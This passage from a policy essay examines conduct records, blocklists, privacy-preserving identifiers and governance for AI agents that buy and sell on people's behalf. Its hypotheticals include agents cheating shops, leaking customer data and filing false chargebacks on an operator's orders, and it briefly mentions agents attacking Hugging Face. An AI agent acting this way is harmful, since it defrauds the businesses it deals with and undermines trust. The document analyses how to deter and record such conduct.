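The evidence from Chile is less favourable. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) examines a deletion of default records there. After the deletion, people who now looked safer to lenders borrowed 11.8% more, while people who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. The second group accounted for more of the lending, so total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Apparent risk rose most for poorer people with clean records and short credit histories, because they had depended on the absence of a default to set them apart.

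Suppose 90 agents have clean records and a 1% chance of cheating, while ten have an old offence and a 20% chance. If a registry deletes the offences, a shop can't tell the 100 agents apart and sees only their average risk of 2.9%. The ten then look much safer than they are, and each of the 90 looks almost three times as risky as it really is.

Lenders without individual records may also judge people by their group. In 2017, American credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from their reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from parts of the market where these records were common. A shop that can't see an agent's offences might similarly judge it by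 its model, provider or country.

Deletion looks more attractive in Sweden than in Chile, but the policies were very different. Sweden shortened the wait for deletion by about six months, and banks could still see recent defaults. I therefore take the Swedish result as support for expiry dates and the Chilean result as a warning against erasing a record entirely.

### How soon a record goes stale

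Human borrowers change slowly, but an operator can replace an agent's model overnight. There appears to be no published measurement of how quickly an agent's record loses its value as a result. A simple model at least shows what matters. If each update has a probability q of changing the behaviour that a report describes, the chance that the report is still accurate after k updates is

(1 − q)ᵏ.

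Suppose an operator updates an agent every two months, and each update has a probability q of making an earlier report inaccurate. If q is 10%, a report has a 53% chance of still being accurate after one year, but only a 4% chance after the five years that MATCH keeps a record. If q is 50%, the chance is below 2% after one year. The model swaps that Kang and colleagues tested don't establish q, because their effects varied too much.

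Reports attached to temporary identifiers become outdated even faster. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) tracked internet addresses for two months. More than 60% of the machines kept one address, but some of the others changed theirs regularly, with a median period of 24 hours. A blocklist entry for one of those machines could therefore point to a different machine the next day. Similarly, an entry that identifies an agent by its rented server could later point to a different agent.

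The formula doesn't apply to a principal who orders goods and refuses to pay, because a new model won't change the principal's intentions. An expiry date should therefore depend on the offence.

### Safeguards for those listed

The card lists suggest what a fairer record of agents' conduct would need.

| Safeguard | On the card lists | For agents |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A firm may learn of its listing years later | Alert the principal as soon as somebody files a report |
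| Evidence | For MATCH, the acquirer needs only a reason to believe | Require logs or receipts, and a second independent finding before a ban |
| Correction | The company that made the listing decides | Let somebody other than the reporter decide |
| Expiry | Five years | End the listing for a software fault on proof of repair, and for fraud after a fixed term |
| Graded sanctions | Most processors refuse everyone listed | Restrict only what the agent misused |

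MATCH already has a version of the repair rule. A merchant listed for poor security can get off the list with a certificate from an approved examiner, and can apply directly if its acquirer won't help. Similarly, an operator whose agent leaked data could submit a new version of the agent for testing.

Graded sanctions would do the most to reduce the harm from errors. Other shops could insist that the printer-parts agent use a payment method it can't reverse. An agent that leaked customer data could still buy stationery. These restrictions can take effect immediately, which matters when an agent makes 1,000 deals a minute. They also leave an innocent principal with most of its business while someone reviews the evidence.

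A correction also has to reach everybody who saw the mistake. Mastercard stores each MATCH search for a year and alerts the acquirer that ran it if another acquirer later lists the merchant. A bureau could use the same method to notify earlier readers that it has withdrawn a report. A public registry can't, because it has no record of who has read or copied an entry. A transparency log also can't delete a false accusation, so it should store only a fingerprint of each report and leave the text with a bureau that can erase it.

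If all 29,300 flagged principals appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the registry would need only four full-time reviewers to handle them in a year. But complaints to the CFPB rose almost nineteenfold between 2019 and 2025, and a similar rise in appeals would require more than 75 reviewers. A deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would discourage guilty principals from appealing, but it would have to be small enough for a hobbyist to risk.

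## What the records reveal about people

A principal needs logs and receipts to contest a false report, but these also show what the principal bought, searched for and wrote. Flanagan imagines a traveller whose agent has to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets the traveller to a job interview without the current employer finding out. The instructions given to the agent would reveal the medical condition, the budget and the job search, while a browsing history would show only visits to a few airlines' websites.

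The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats any information about an identifiable living person as personal data. A complaint that an agent left an order unpaid is therefore personal data if someone could reasonably work out which person the agent was acting for. The law doesn't give companies this protection, so a record of a supermarket chain's purchasing agent mostly falls outside it.

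### Content, timing and links

A conduct record can expose people through what an entry contains, when it appears, or which other entries share its identifier.

| Exposure | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A disputed order names a medicine | Publish only a fingerprint of the report |
| Timing | A recruitment site logs an entry one second after an agent contacts it from an employer's network | Publish entries in batches |
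| Linking | A pharmacy, a landlord and a job board all record the same agent number | Use a different identifier for each service |

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that an independent service record what agents do and register the important records in a transparency log. They would allow the log to hold only a fingerprint of a conversation, but point out that the entry still reveals that an interaction took place and when. Registering records in daily batches would hide the exact time but delay warnings by up to a day.

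Linking records can reveal far more than any single entry. Chan and colleagues note that the access keys services issue today usually identify a user or device only to the issuing service. An agent ID that works everywhere would remove that separation. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), an individual proposal without IETF endorsement, describes one such design. Every request carries a permanent number for the agent and another for its owner. The owner's number may be a national identity number where the law allows it.

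Hood acknowledges that anyone with several of an agent's records could build a profile of its behaviour. One suggested remedy is for owners to register several agents under separate owner numbers. That would protect a patient who doesn't want a landlord to know about a prescription, but it would also let a swindler spread a bad record across several numbers.

### How a PPID works

Hadfield and colleagues base their proposal for agent IDs on pairwise pseudonymous identifiers (PPIDs). A PPID is different for each relying party, and only a registry can trace it to the principal.

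1. The principal registers the agent with a third-party registry, which records who answers for it.
2. The registry gives the agent a different identifier for each shop.
3. The agent shows the shop its identifier. The shop can ignore it, ask the registry only whether it exists, or request details such as the agent's spending authority.
4. If the agent causes harm, the shop sends the identifier to the registry, which can trace the principal. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

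Hadfield and colleagues compare a PPID to a license plate. The comparison fits the fourth step but not the second, because everyone sees the same plate on a car.

OpenID Connect, a standard for signing in to one website with an account from another, includes a simple recipe for pairwise identifiers. Adapted to agents, it would be

PPID = hash(shop's name, principal's account, registry's secret).

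The same shop always sees the same PPID, so it can remember the agent. Another shop's name produces an unrelated PPID, and nobody without the secret can link the two. The formula should use the principal's account rather than the agent's, because otherwise the principal would get a new PPID at every shop with each new agent.

A PPID hides little if the agent also has to give a delivery address or a card number, as it would when ordering printer parts. It is more useful for buying data or online services. Each time a shop asks the registry to confirm a PPID, the registry also learns which shop the agent is visiting and when. A signed certificate that the shop could check offline would avoid this.

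### One agent and three shops

PPIDs stop shops from tracking people across services, and for the same reason they stop shops from warning each other. Suppose an agent has dealt with shops A and B four times each and cheated each shop three times. When it approaches shop C for the first time, A and B can't warn C about it.

| | Shop A | Shop B | Shop C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier the shop sees | K7 | Q2 | M9 |
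| The shop's own dealings | 1 good, 3 bad | 1 good, 3 bad | None |
| Beta rating from its own dealings | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Beta rating from all eight dealings | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Shop A can publish a complaint about K7, but shop C knows the same agent as M9, so its search will find nothing. Each complaint in a public registry would be useful only to the shop that wrote it. Using separate names also weakens deterrence. If each of the three shops provides a third of the agent's business, each can deter a theft of up to $33 by itself at δ = 0.99, compared with $99 if all three could recognise the agent.

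The registry that holds the links could solve this by combining the reports. Shop A would report K7, the registry would add the complaint to the principal's file, and shop C would receive a rating for M9. The identity registry would then become a reporting bureau, with a file of everything its members report about each principal.

Even the joined rating could reveal which identifiers are linked. Shop A could file a complaint about K7 and ask shop C which of its identifiers had just lost points. The registry could make this harder by rounding the ratings and updating them only occasionally, but shops would then get later, less precise warnings.

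Alternatively, the principal could choose to prove that K7 and M9 belong together. Honest agents could then take a good reputation to a new shop, but a cheat would not reveal the link.

### Blocking an agent without naming it

Cryptography lets shops share a blocklist without anyone holding the links. *Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au and colleagues, 2007) introduced this scheme, usually called BLAC, for anonymous users of websites. An agent could also use it on behalf of its principal.

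The principal gets a credential from an issuer that checks their identity. The credential contains a secret number, x, which the issuer never sees. At each visit, the agent takes a new number, b, computes bˣ and gives the shop both numbers as a "ticket". The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number, or uses an equivalent method, so that working out x from the ticket is infeasible when the numbers are large enough.

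A toy version of the scheme keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. An agent whose secret number is 3 uses b = 2 at shop A and leaves the ticket (2, 8), because 2³ is 8. At shop C it uses b = 3 and leaves (3, 4), because 3³ is 27, which has a remainder of 4. With realistic numbers, nobody could tell that one agent made both tickets.

If the agent steals from shop A, the shop adds (2, 8) to a shared blocklist. At its next visit to any of the shops, an agent has to prove that its secret doesn't turn 2 into 8, which the thief can't do. An agent with the secret 5 can, because 2⁵ is 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the shop that the statement is true without revealing the secret. It also has to prove that its credential is genuine and that it made today's ticket with the same secret.

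The agent can check the list before it visits a shop, so an innocent principal can discover a false listing immediately. The companies on the card industry's lists had no such warning. But to contest the listing, the principal may have to admit that the ticket is theirs.

BLAC's main drawback is that every visit requires a separate proof for each ticket on the list. If the list held one ticket for each of the 29,300 flagged agents in the earlier example, an agent that makes 1,000 deals a minute would need about 488,000 proofs a second, and the shops would have to verify all of them.

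Later schemes reduce this cost or add features:

- PEREA, which Tsang and colleagues published in 2008, makes the shop's work independent of the length of the list. In return, the shop has to spot an offence before the user has logged in a fixed number of further times. If that number were ten, an agent making 1,000 deals a minute at one shop would be safe in less than a second.
- BLACR (Au, Kapadia and Susilo, 2012) lets services give anonymous sessions positive or negative scores. Users then prove that their total is high enough, so a good record can count as well as a bad one.
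- SNARKBlock (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2022) lets websites combine each other's blocklists. The work of checking a proof grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from a thousand entries to a million only about doubles it. The user still has to prepare new proofs as the list grows.

These schemes would let shop C refuse the thief without learning anything about its other purchases. They still need an issuer that gives each principal only one credential, because a second one would be an identity reset. Victims also couldn't use these schemes to get their money back, since nobody can trace a ticket to a principal. A market could use anonymous blocklists for small purchases and require a traceable PPID for purchases large enough to be worth a lawsuit.

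### What has leaked so far

The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax shows the risk of storing records centrally. Intruders broke into the website where people dispute errors in their credit reports, using a known software flaw that Equifax hadn't fixed. They went unnoticed for 76 days and took data on about 147 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle the resulting claims.

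Equifax reported no sign that the intruders had reached its main credit-reporting databases. The damage came from the theft of identity data, which bureaus use to match reports to people. A PPID registry would hold similar data, along with the links between identifiers. It could issue new PPIDs after a breach, but the stolen links would still reveal who was behind every earlier dealing.

Public records can expose information without a break-in. Certificate logs list the names of websites, which sometimes include internal systems or products that a company hasn't announced. In *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018) obtained certificates for decoy websites and monitored attempts to reach them. Outsiders used the logs to find targets and began scanning within minutes. A log of registered agents would attract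 the same attention, and a name such as "layoff-planning" could itself reveal that a company is considering layoffs.

A website owner can avoid listing every name under a domain by using a wildcard certificate, which covers them all. A log could similarly register all of a firm's agents as a group, but a shop could then no longer use the log to check whether the firm had registered a particular agent.

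Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026, had a worse leak. According to the security firm Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a misconfigured database let outsiders read and change all the platform's data. The leak exposed 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Fortune (2026) reported that some messages contained credentials for other services. Okta's *Agents run amok* adds that one table held the email addresses people had used to register their agents.

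About 17,000 people owned the network's agents, an average of nearly 90 each. An intruder could have found out who owned an agent, read its messages and then used its key to post scams in its name. If those scams were entered in a conduct record, the same breach would take away the owner's privacy and give them a bad reputation.

When each shop keeps its own records, a leak exposes only that shop's customers, though a small shop may be easier to break into than a credit bureau.

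### Records that nobody can erase

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in certain cases, such as when the record-keeper no longer needs it or had no lawful reason to hold it. One exception covers data that somebody needs for a legal claim, so the principal behind the missing printer parts couldn't make the shop delete its evidence during a dispute. But the right conflicts with a ledger or log that keeps every entry forever.

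The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this conflict in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), adopted in final form on 7 July. Under the guidelines, an account's identifier on a blockchain is personal data if people could reasonably use it to identify someone, and so is a purchase linked to that person. The EDPB also writes that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked" to justify breaking the law.

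It recommends keeping personal data off the blockchain, or storing only something that becomes meaningless once the record-keeper deletes the data held elsewhere.

| What the blockchain holds | What remains after the outside data is gone |
|---|---|
| Plain text | The full report |
| Encrypted text | Text that someone may decrypt later, if the method fails or the key has leaked |
| Ordinary fingerprint | A code against which anyone can test guesses |
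| Fingerprint made with a secret key | A code that nobody can link to the report, if the key stayed secret and the method holds |
| Cryptographic commitment, a sealed value that only its maker can open | A value that reveals nothing, if the maker used a suitable method |

The EDPB considers ordinary fingerprints generally insufficient on a public blockchain. A short complaint, for example, can be guessed from its fingerprint. Someone who knows an agent's number would have to try only 730 million possible reports to find complaints about it, assuming 365 possible dates, 100,000 possible amounts and 20 offence codes. A modern graphics card can compute the fingerprints of all these reports in about a second. Adding a long random number to each report would stop this guessing, and deleting every copy of that number would permanently prevent anyone from matching the fingerprint to the report.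 The transparency log recommended earlier for incident reports should therefore use keyed fingerprints or commitments.

A public registry has a harder problem because shops have to be able to find the complaints about an agent. ERC-8004 therefore publishes the agent's number beside each rating. If that number can be traced to a person, the person may have a right to have it erased, but the rating is of little use to shops without it. The EDPB accepts permanent public storage only when the purpose requires it and an assessment shows that the risks are under control. That would be hard to argue for a complaint about an agent whose model may change within months.

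Corrections are easier, because the EDPB accepts that a later entry cancelling an earlier one is sometimes enough, which is how ERC-8004 handles revoked feedback. The EDPB also advises organisations to prefer blockchains where an authority decides who may take part, because this makes it clearer who has to answer a request. The EDPB (2026) reports that some people complained during the consultation that the guidelines "ban public blockchains", but it kept that preference.

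Hood proposes blanking out the personal details in old entries while leaving the entries in place, but doesn't specify how. Each record in Hood's design contains a hash of the one before, and blanking a field changes that record's hash. An auditor could no longer confirm that the rest of the record was unchanged unless the design had hashed its fields separately from the start.

Expiring logs may be more practical. Operators of certificate logs already run separate logs for certificates that expire in different periods, and close each log once its certificates have expired. A registry could do the same for agent reports, with one log for each year in which reports expire. Outsiders could still keep copies, so the entries would also need protection against guessing.

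### The privacy debate at IETF 127

Engineers discussed these questions at IETF 127, the standards body's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. One session, called AUDIT, considered whether to start work on common audit records for agents. The IETF had declined an earlier request for the session in July, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The November agenda included privacy in a ten-minute overview of the architecture and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope.

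The main argument for detailed records is that they help establish liability. If an agent exceeds its travel budget, somebody has to find out whether the user, the agent or the booking service was at fault. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's sample records identify both the agent and its user, and a shared trace number links the user's instruction to the agent's actions. An auditor could follow that number through every service involved.

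Flanagan, who attended the meeting, worries that services could use the same information to follow a person across different parts of their life. A service can often confirm that an agent has permission to act without learning who gave that permission. The slides for an earlier IETF effort, *Web Bot Auth BoF* (2025), covered agents that act for users but left out identifying the particular user.

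Kuehlewind and Birkholz share some of Flanagan's concerns. They warn that a trace can reveal roughly how large a job is and who took part in it, and that companies already use such data to profile accounts. They suggest encrypting the trace number so that only chosen auditors can read it, or replacing it with pairwise identifiers where nobody needs to connect an agent's activity across services. A shared conduct record depends on that connection, so it again requires either a trusted party that holds the links or a proof like BLAC's that works without them.

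## Who controls the record

Whoever holds the links between an agent's identifiers, or settles disputes about its conduct, can abuse that position. For example, a bureau might discard a complaint about an agent because the agent's provider is one of the bureau's best customers. Governance capture occurs when the parties being tracked control the record, or when someone uses it for a purpose other than showing who is reliable.

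Firms listed in a record can gain control of it by paying or pressuring the record-keeper. A dominant platform can become too important to exclude, or impose its own rules on everyone else. The record-keeper can put its own revenue ahead of accuracy, and a state can use the record to watch or punish people.

### When the plant pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get an outside audit of their emissions every year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often for less than the emissions measurements would have cost, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements.

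Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Half kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring.
- An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning. Each reading had a 20% chance of a second check.
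- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants that weren't paying them, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old system's failure.

The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. A conduct record for agents is supposed to work the same way, with operators taking more care once they expect accurate reports.

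Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't say which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than an agent's conduct. An inspector can return to the same chimney two weeks later, but an agent might not behave the same way if a negotiation were rerun, so a second reviewer would have to work from logs and receipts.

The experiment is relevant to how a record should be funded. A public registry can't charge its readers, so operators who want a good score are the obvious source of money. A bureau funded by its members' fees has less reason to inflate agents' scores. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. But a member-funded bureau that gets a third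 of its income from one marketplace will hesitate to expel it for false reports.

### When a competitor arrives

Competition may not cure a biased record-keeper. Bond ratings are a cautionary example, because there too the rated company pays. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated that business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

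*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch grew faster, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields and worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies in the riskier of two broad rating classes were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies in the safer class when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

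Nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random, so something else could have caused the decline. Defaults might have been harder to predict in the industries where Fitch did best, for instance, but Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default no worse there. They suggest that an agency stays honest to protect the future profits its reputation will bring, and that a competitor reduces those profits.

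The deterrence formula for agents expresses the same idea. Suppose a scoring service earns $1,000 a month from its reputation and would lose all that income if anyone exposed a false score. With δ = 0.99 per month, it gains nothing by taking a bribe of up to $99,000. If a rival takes half its business, the limit falls to $49,500.

### A blocklist in court

A listed firm can also pressure a record-keeper by suing it. Spamhaus, a British non-profit, publishes a spam blocklist that email providers use. In 2006 e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company, sued Spamhaus in Illinois for defamation and interference with its business.

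Spamhaus first contested the court's authority over it, then stopped defending itself. The court therefore ruled for e360 by default, without a trial on whether e360 belonged on Spamhaus's list. It awarded e360 $11,715,000 based on a sworn statement by the company's owner, and issued an injunction. A month later e360 asked the judge to hold Spamhaus in contempt for ignoring the injunction. The judge declined for the time being, according to the Northern District of Illinois' *e360 Insight vs. The Spamhaus Project* (2006).

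In 2007, an appeals court let the default judgment stand but threw out the damages and the injunction (FindLaw, *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*, 2007). After a trial on damages alone, e360 got $27,002, which Judge Hamilton (2011) reduced to $3 in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*. e360 had raised its claim to as much as $135 million, but it missed so many deadlines that the trial judge excluded most of its evidence, and the rest measured lost revenue instead of lost profit.

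Spamhaus (2011) called the outcome of the lawsuit against it a victory, but the case took five years. A smaller record-keeper might well delete an accurate entry to avoid such a lawsuit. An anonymous reviewer on a public ledger is harder to sue, which protects both honest and dishonest reviewers.

The case also shows how hard it is for a listed company to prove its losses. Spamhaus did not block mail itself. It gave its list away without recording who used it, so Hamilton doubted that Spamhaus's staff could have told e360 how many messages the list had stopped. An agent listed on a public registry would have the same difficulty.

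### Browser makers and governments

An open record can still have a handful of gatekeepers. Anyone can run a certificate log, but it is of little use unless browsers accept its timestamps. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which certificate authorities their browsers trust, and Google and Apple keep lists of approved logs. Google also runs its own logs and certificate authority, so it competes with companies it judges. Until 2022, Chrome's rules generally required a timestamp from at least one Google log.

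The browser makers have used this power to punish careless certificate authorities and to resist government surveillance. In 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a state certificate that would let the government read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject it. In December 2020, those three companies and Microsoft blocked a new Kazakh state certificate.

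If shops accepted only registered agents, a state that controlled the registry could revoke the registration of a newspaper's research agent, or look up whose agent had contacted a lawyer. Either would be simpler than falsifying reports of conduct. Courts can also order a private record-keeper to change its entries. Spamhaus could ignore such an order for a while because it was abroad, but a bureau with offices in the same country as the court could not.

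### Cloudflare's programme for bots and agents

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and filters their automated traffic, comes closest to filling the browser makers' role for agents. It maintains a directory of bots and agents called BotBase and labels some of them "Verified". Cloudflare's *Verified bots* gives two conditions for this label. The bot must identify itself honestly, for example with a cryptographic signature, and it must behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt, the file where a website's owner states what bots may do.

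Until July 2026, Cloudflare had a separate category for "signed agents", which end users direct and whose requests carry a signature. It now includes them in the Verified group. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced repeated checks on whether these bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them to. The label now depends partly on conduct, but it doesn't show whether an agent pays its bills.

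*Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, explains that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. A Verified agent can enter if the site allows agents, but since 15 September Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from new customers' pages with advertisements. Lee and Becker call losing trusted status on the more than 20% of web domains behind Cloudflare "a deterrent with teeth". If those sites supplied a fifth of an agent's business in the earlier example, exclusion from all of them would cost it $19.80.

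Cloudflare writes the criteria, applies them and can change them quickly. In July it announced that, starting in September, customers who block AI training would also block crawlers that combine training with search, including Google's. In August it set four disclosure requirements that determine whether such a crawler is exempt from the block, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026).

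An operator who disagrees with Cloudflare's decision about a bot has to go back to Cloudflare. Laxman admits in *BotBase for Operators* that applying used to feel like a "black box". Employees judged each bot against an internal rubric, and operators had to email support to learn whether anyone had looked at their application. Software now performs the routine checks and refers doubtful cases to staff. Laxman promises that rejected operators will see the reason and what to fix, but according to Cloudflare's documentation, the dashboard doesn't show the reason and operators should contact support. Neither source offers an appeal to anyone outside the company.

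Cloudflare also has money at stake. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) advertises tools that let websites decide which agents get in and charge them for access. The company also sells remote browsers for agents, and Cloudflare's *The age of agents* placed that product in the signed-agent category, which the company polices. In July it began a pilot that shares signals from its network with OpenAI, whose agents it also judges. These interests don't prove that Cloudflare has favoured anyone, but an outsider would have trouble checking.

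Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, objected to an earlier version of this arrangement, a list of AI crawlers that customers could block with one click. They put Cloudflare's share of the market for protection against bots and denial-of-service attacks at more than 82%. They worried that a newcomer competing with one of Cloudflare's partners might end up on the list, but gave no example of that happening. They wanted an open standard under which each site states its own terms and every crawler that follows them gets equal treatment.

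Agent Community raised a more practical complaint about the Verified and signed-agent programmes, which required agents to have a minimum amount of traffic. Cloudflare removed inactive agents until their traffic returned. Such a rule keeps a directory free of inactive entries, but it would exclude a hobbyist's agent that shops twice a month.

Cloudflare's main answer is that each site owner has the final say. That is true and important, but many owners will never change the default settings. Cloudflare has also proposed a registry format that anyone can use to publish a list of bots and agents. In November it announced a coalition to take agent identity to standards bodies but did not name the members, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not serve people who would be at risk if they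 could be identified.

Some companies are too important for a gatekeeper's customers to exclude. Cloudflare argues that publishers are reluctant to block Google's crawler, even if they dislike how Google's AI products use their work, because they depend on Google's search engine for visitors. Cloudflare is in a dispute with Google over this, but its reasoning is sound. A shop that gets half its orders through one company's purchasing agents will keep accepting those agents whatever is on their record.

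### Decentralised storage, concentrated judgement

No company admits agents to ERC-8004 or deletes reviews from it. But most shops will rely on a scoring service to make sense of the entries, and if one service becomes the usual choice, its formula will determine which agents get work. The service could secretly raise the scores of operators who pay it. Competitors could check its scores against the open entries only if it published its formula.

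Local records of agents' behavior can become concentrated even without a central registry, because thousands of websites can hire the same firm to keep them. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe Precursor, a Cloudflare product that tracks a visitor's behavior throughout a session to tell people from bots. In 24 hours it made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly equivalent to domains). Each site can set its own policy, but all of them depend on Cloudflare's interpretation of the evidence. If that interpretation is wrong, thousands of sites could refuse an honest agent, and there would be no shared record to correct.

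Decentralising the storage of reports therefore makes some abuses easier to see, but it doesn't stop shops from handing their judgement to one firm.

### Splitting up the work

One remedy is to divide the work between bodies with different interests. A registrar would record who is responsible for each agent, a separate judge would settle disputes, and the parties who rely on the agent would choose the penalty. The existing systems mostly combine these jobs.

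| Record | Who writes the rules | Who lists or approves | Who turns parties away | Who reviews a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates | Browser makers | Browser makers | Browsers | Browser makers |
| Spamhaus blocklist | Spamhaus | Spamhaus | Email providers | Spamhaus, or a court |
| MATCH | Mastercard | The merchant's former acquirer | Other acquirers | The same acquirer, or an ombudsman in Britain |
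| Cloudflare's Verified label | Cloudflare | Cloudflare | Site owners, often by default | Cloudflare |

Having someone other than the registrar judge disputes would help most, because a wrongly listed operator could then appeal to somebody who didn't make the mistake. It would also make bribery harder, since paying the registrar wouldn't settle the dispute. Having someone else decide the penalty would help less, because many relying parties automatically refuse everybody listed, as card processors do with MATCH.

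### Assigning the auditor

Random assignment makes it harder for the parties to influence the judge. Gujarat adopted it statewide in 2015, and J-PAL explains that software now picks the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who inspects a particular plant. An agent registry could choose arbitrators the same way, pay them from a common fund and have a second arbitrator re-examine one ruling in five. An arbitrator who sold ten rulings would then have an 89% chance of having at least one of them reviewed.

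Choosing arbitrators at random is probably the best defence against listed firms, and the evidence for it is unusually good. But it needs a pool of arbitrators that no single company dominates. It also doesn't correct biased rules, because a randomly chosen arbitrator would still apply them.

### Allowing several registries

Having several registries would limit the power of any one operator or government. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* describes how website owners could choose registries that suit their security policies, including lists that other organisations maintain.

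It is crucial who chooses the registry. Suppose five registries each wrongly approve 20% of bad agents, and their mistakes are independent. If a shop accepts approvals from only one registry, a bad agent has a 20% chance of getting in. If the agent can present an approval from any of the five, its chance rises to 67%. Registries that depend on operators' fees would also have a reason to become more lenient, as the older rating agencies may have done when Fitch expanded. Competition is safer when shops choose the registry and pay for it, although each registry then receives only some of the reports.

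### Making records portable

Portability lets an operator move an agent's history to another registry if the current one raises prices or acts unfairly. It weakens a dominant platform more than the other remedies do, because the operator can leave without losing the agent's good reviews.

An operator moving an agent to a new registry would prefer to take only the good reviews. To prevent that, the old registry could keep a separate transparency log for each agent and sign the log's latest root and number of entries. The new registry would recompute the root from the file it received, and if a complaint were missing, the roots would not match. False complaints would transfer too, so an independent judge would still be needed.

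The platforms with the largest records have the least reason to let those records be transferred elsewhere, and existing law may not require them to. The GDPR gives people a right to transfer personal data they have provided to a company. That right doesn't cover what others have reported about them, and companies that run agents don't have it.

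## What the proposed agent identification regimes can support

A portable history is of little use unless readers can tell whose history it is. In 2026, lawmakers in the United States, the governments of Estonia and China, and several groups of researchers proposed ways to tie agents to the people or companies behind them. The proposals are mainly for identity registries, but the identifier a registry issues determines what kind of conduct record anyone can build on it.

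The proposed regimes would handle the following fraud differently. On its operator's instructions, a purchasing agent buys $400 of goods from each of three shops, then tells the card company that nothing arrived and gets the money back. The next morning, the operator launches a copy of the agent, which approaches a fourth shop.

Under the beta rule, each victim rates the agent at 0.33 after one bad dealing. A shop that could see all three complaints would rate it at 0.20. The fourth shop, which has seen none of them, starts the copy at 0.50. To protect that shop, a regime has to connect the three complaints to each other and then to the copy, or keep the copy out.

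### Registration under the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. He was the only sponsor. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists it as pending there. The bill is not yet law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

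The details below come from a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate bill that Warner released on 29 June. The introduced bill is also 25 pages long and cites the same statutes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of it covers the same main provisions, so any changes are probably small.

The bill is mostly about competition. It would let people choose an agent to shop, post or manage their accounts on a large platform, and the platform would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the FTC.

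The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) calls this a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but the draft would register providers rather than individual agents. A provider can be a company with a million customers or a person running one agent for their own use. One registration covers all the provider's agents, so a copy of an agent needs no new entry and stays tied to the provider's name.

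The FTC may let providers register by "self-attestation", or vouching for themselves. The FTC or a certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, in which time an agent that makes 1,000 deals a minute could make about 259 million. Warner's office promises a system that can "quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust", but the FTC's timetable is far too slow for such a fast agent, so curtailing it quickly will depend on the platforms.

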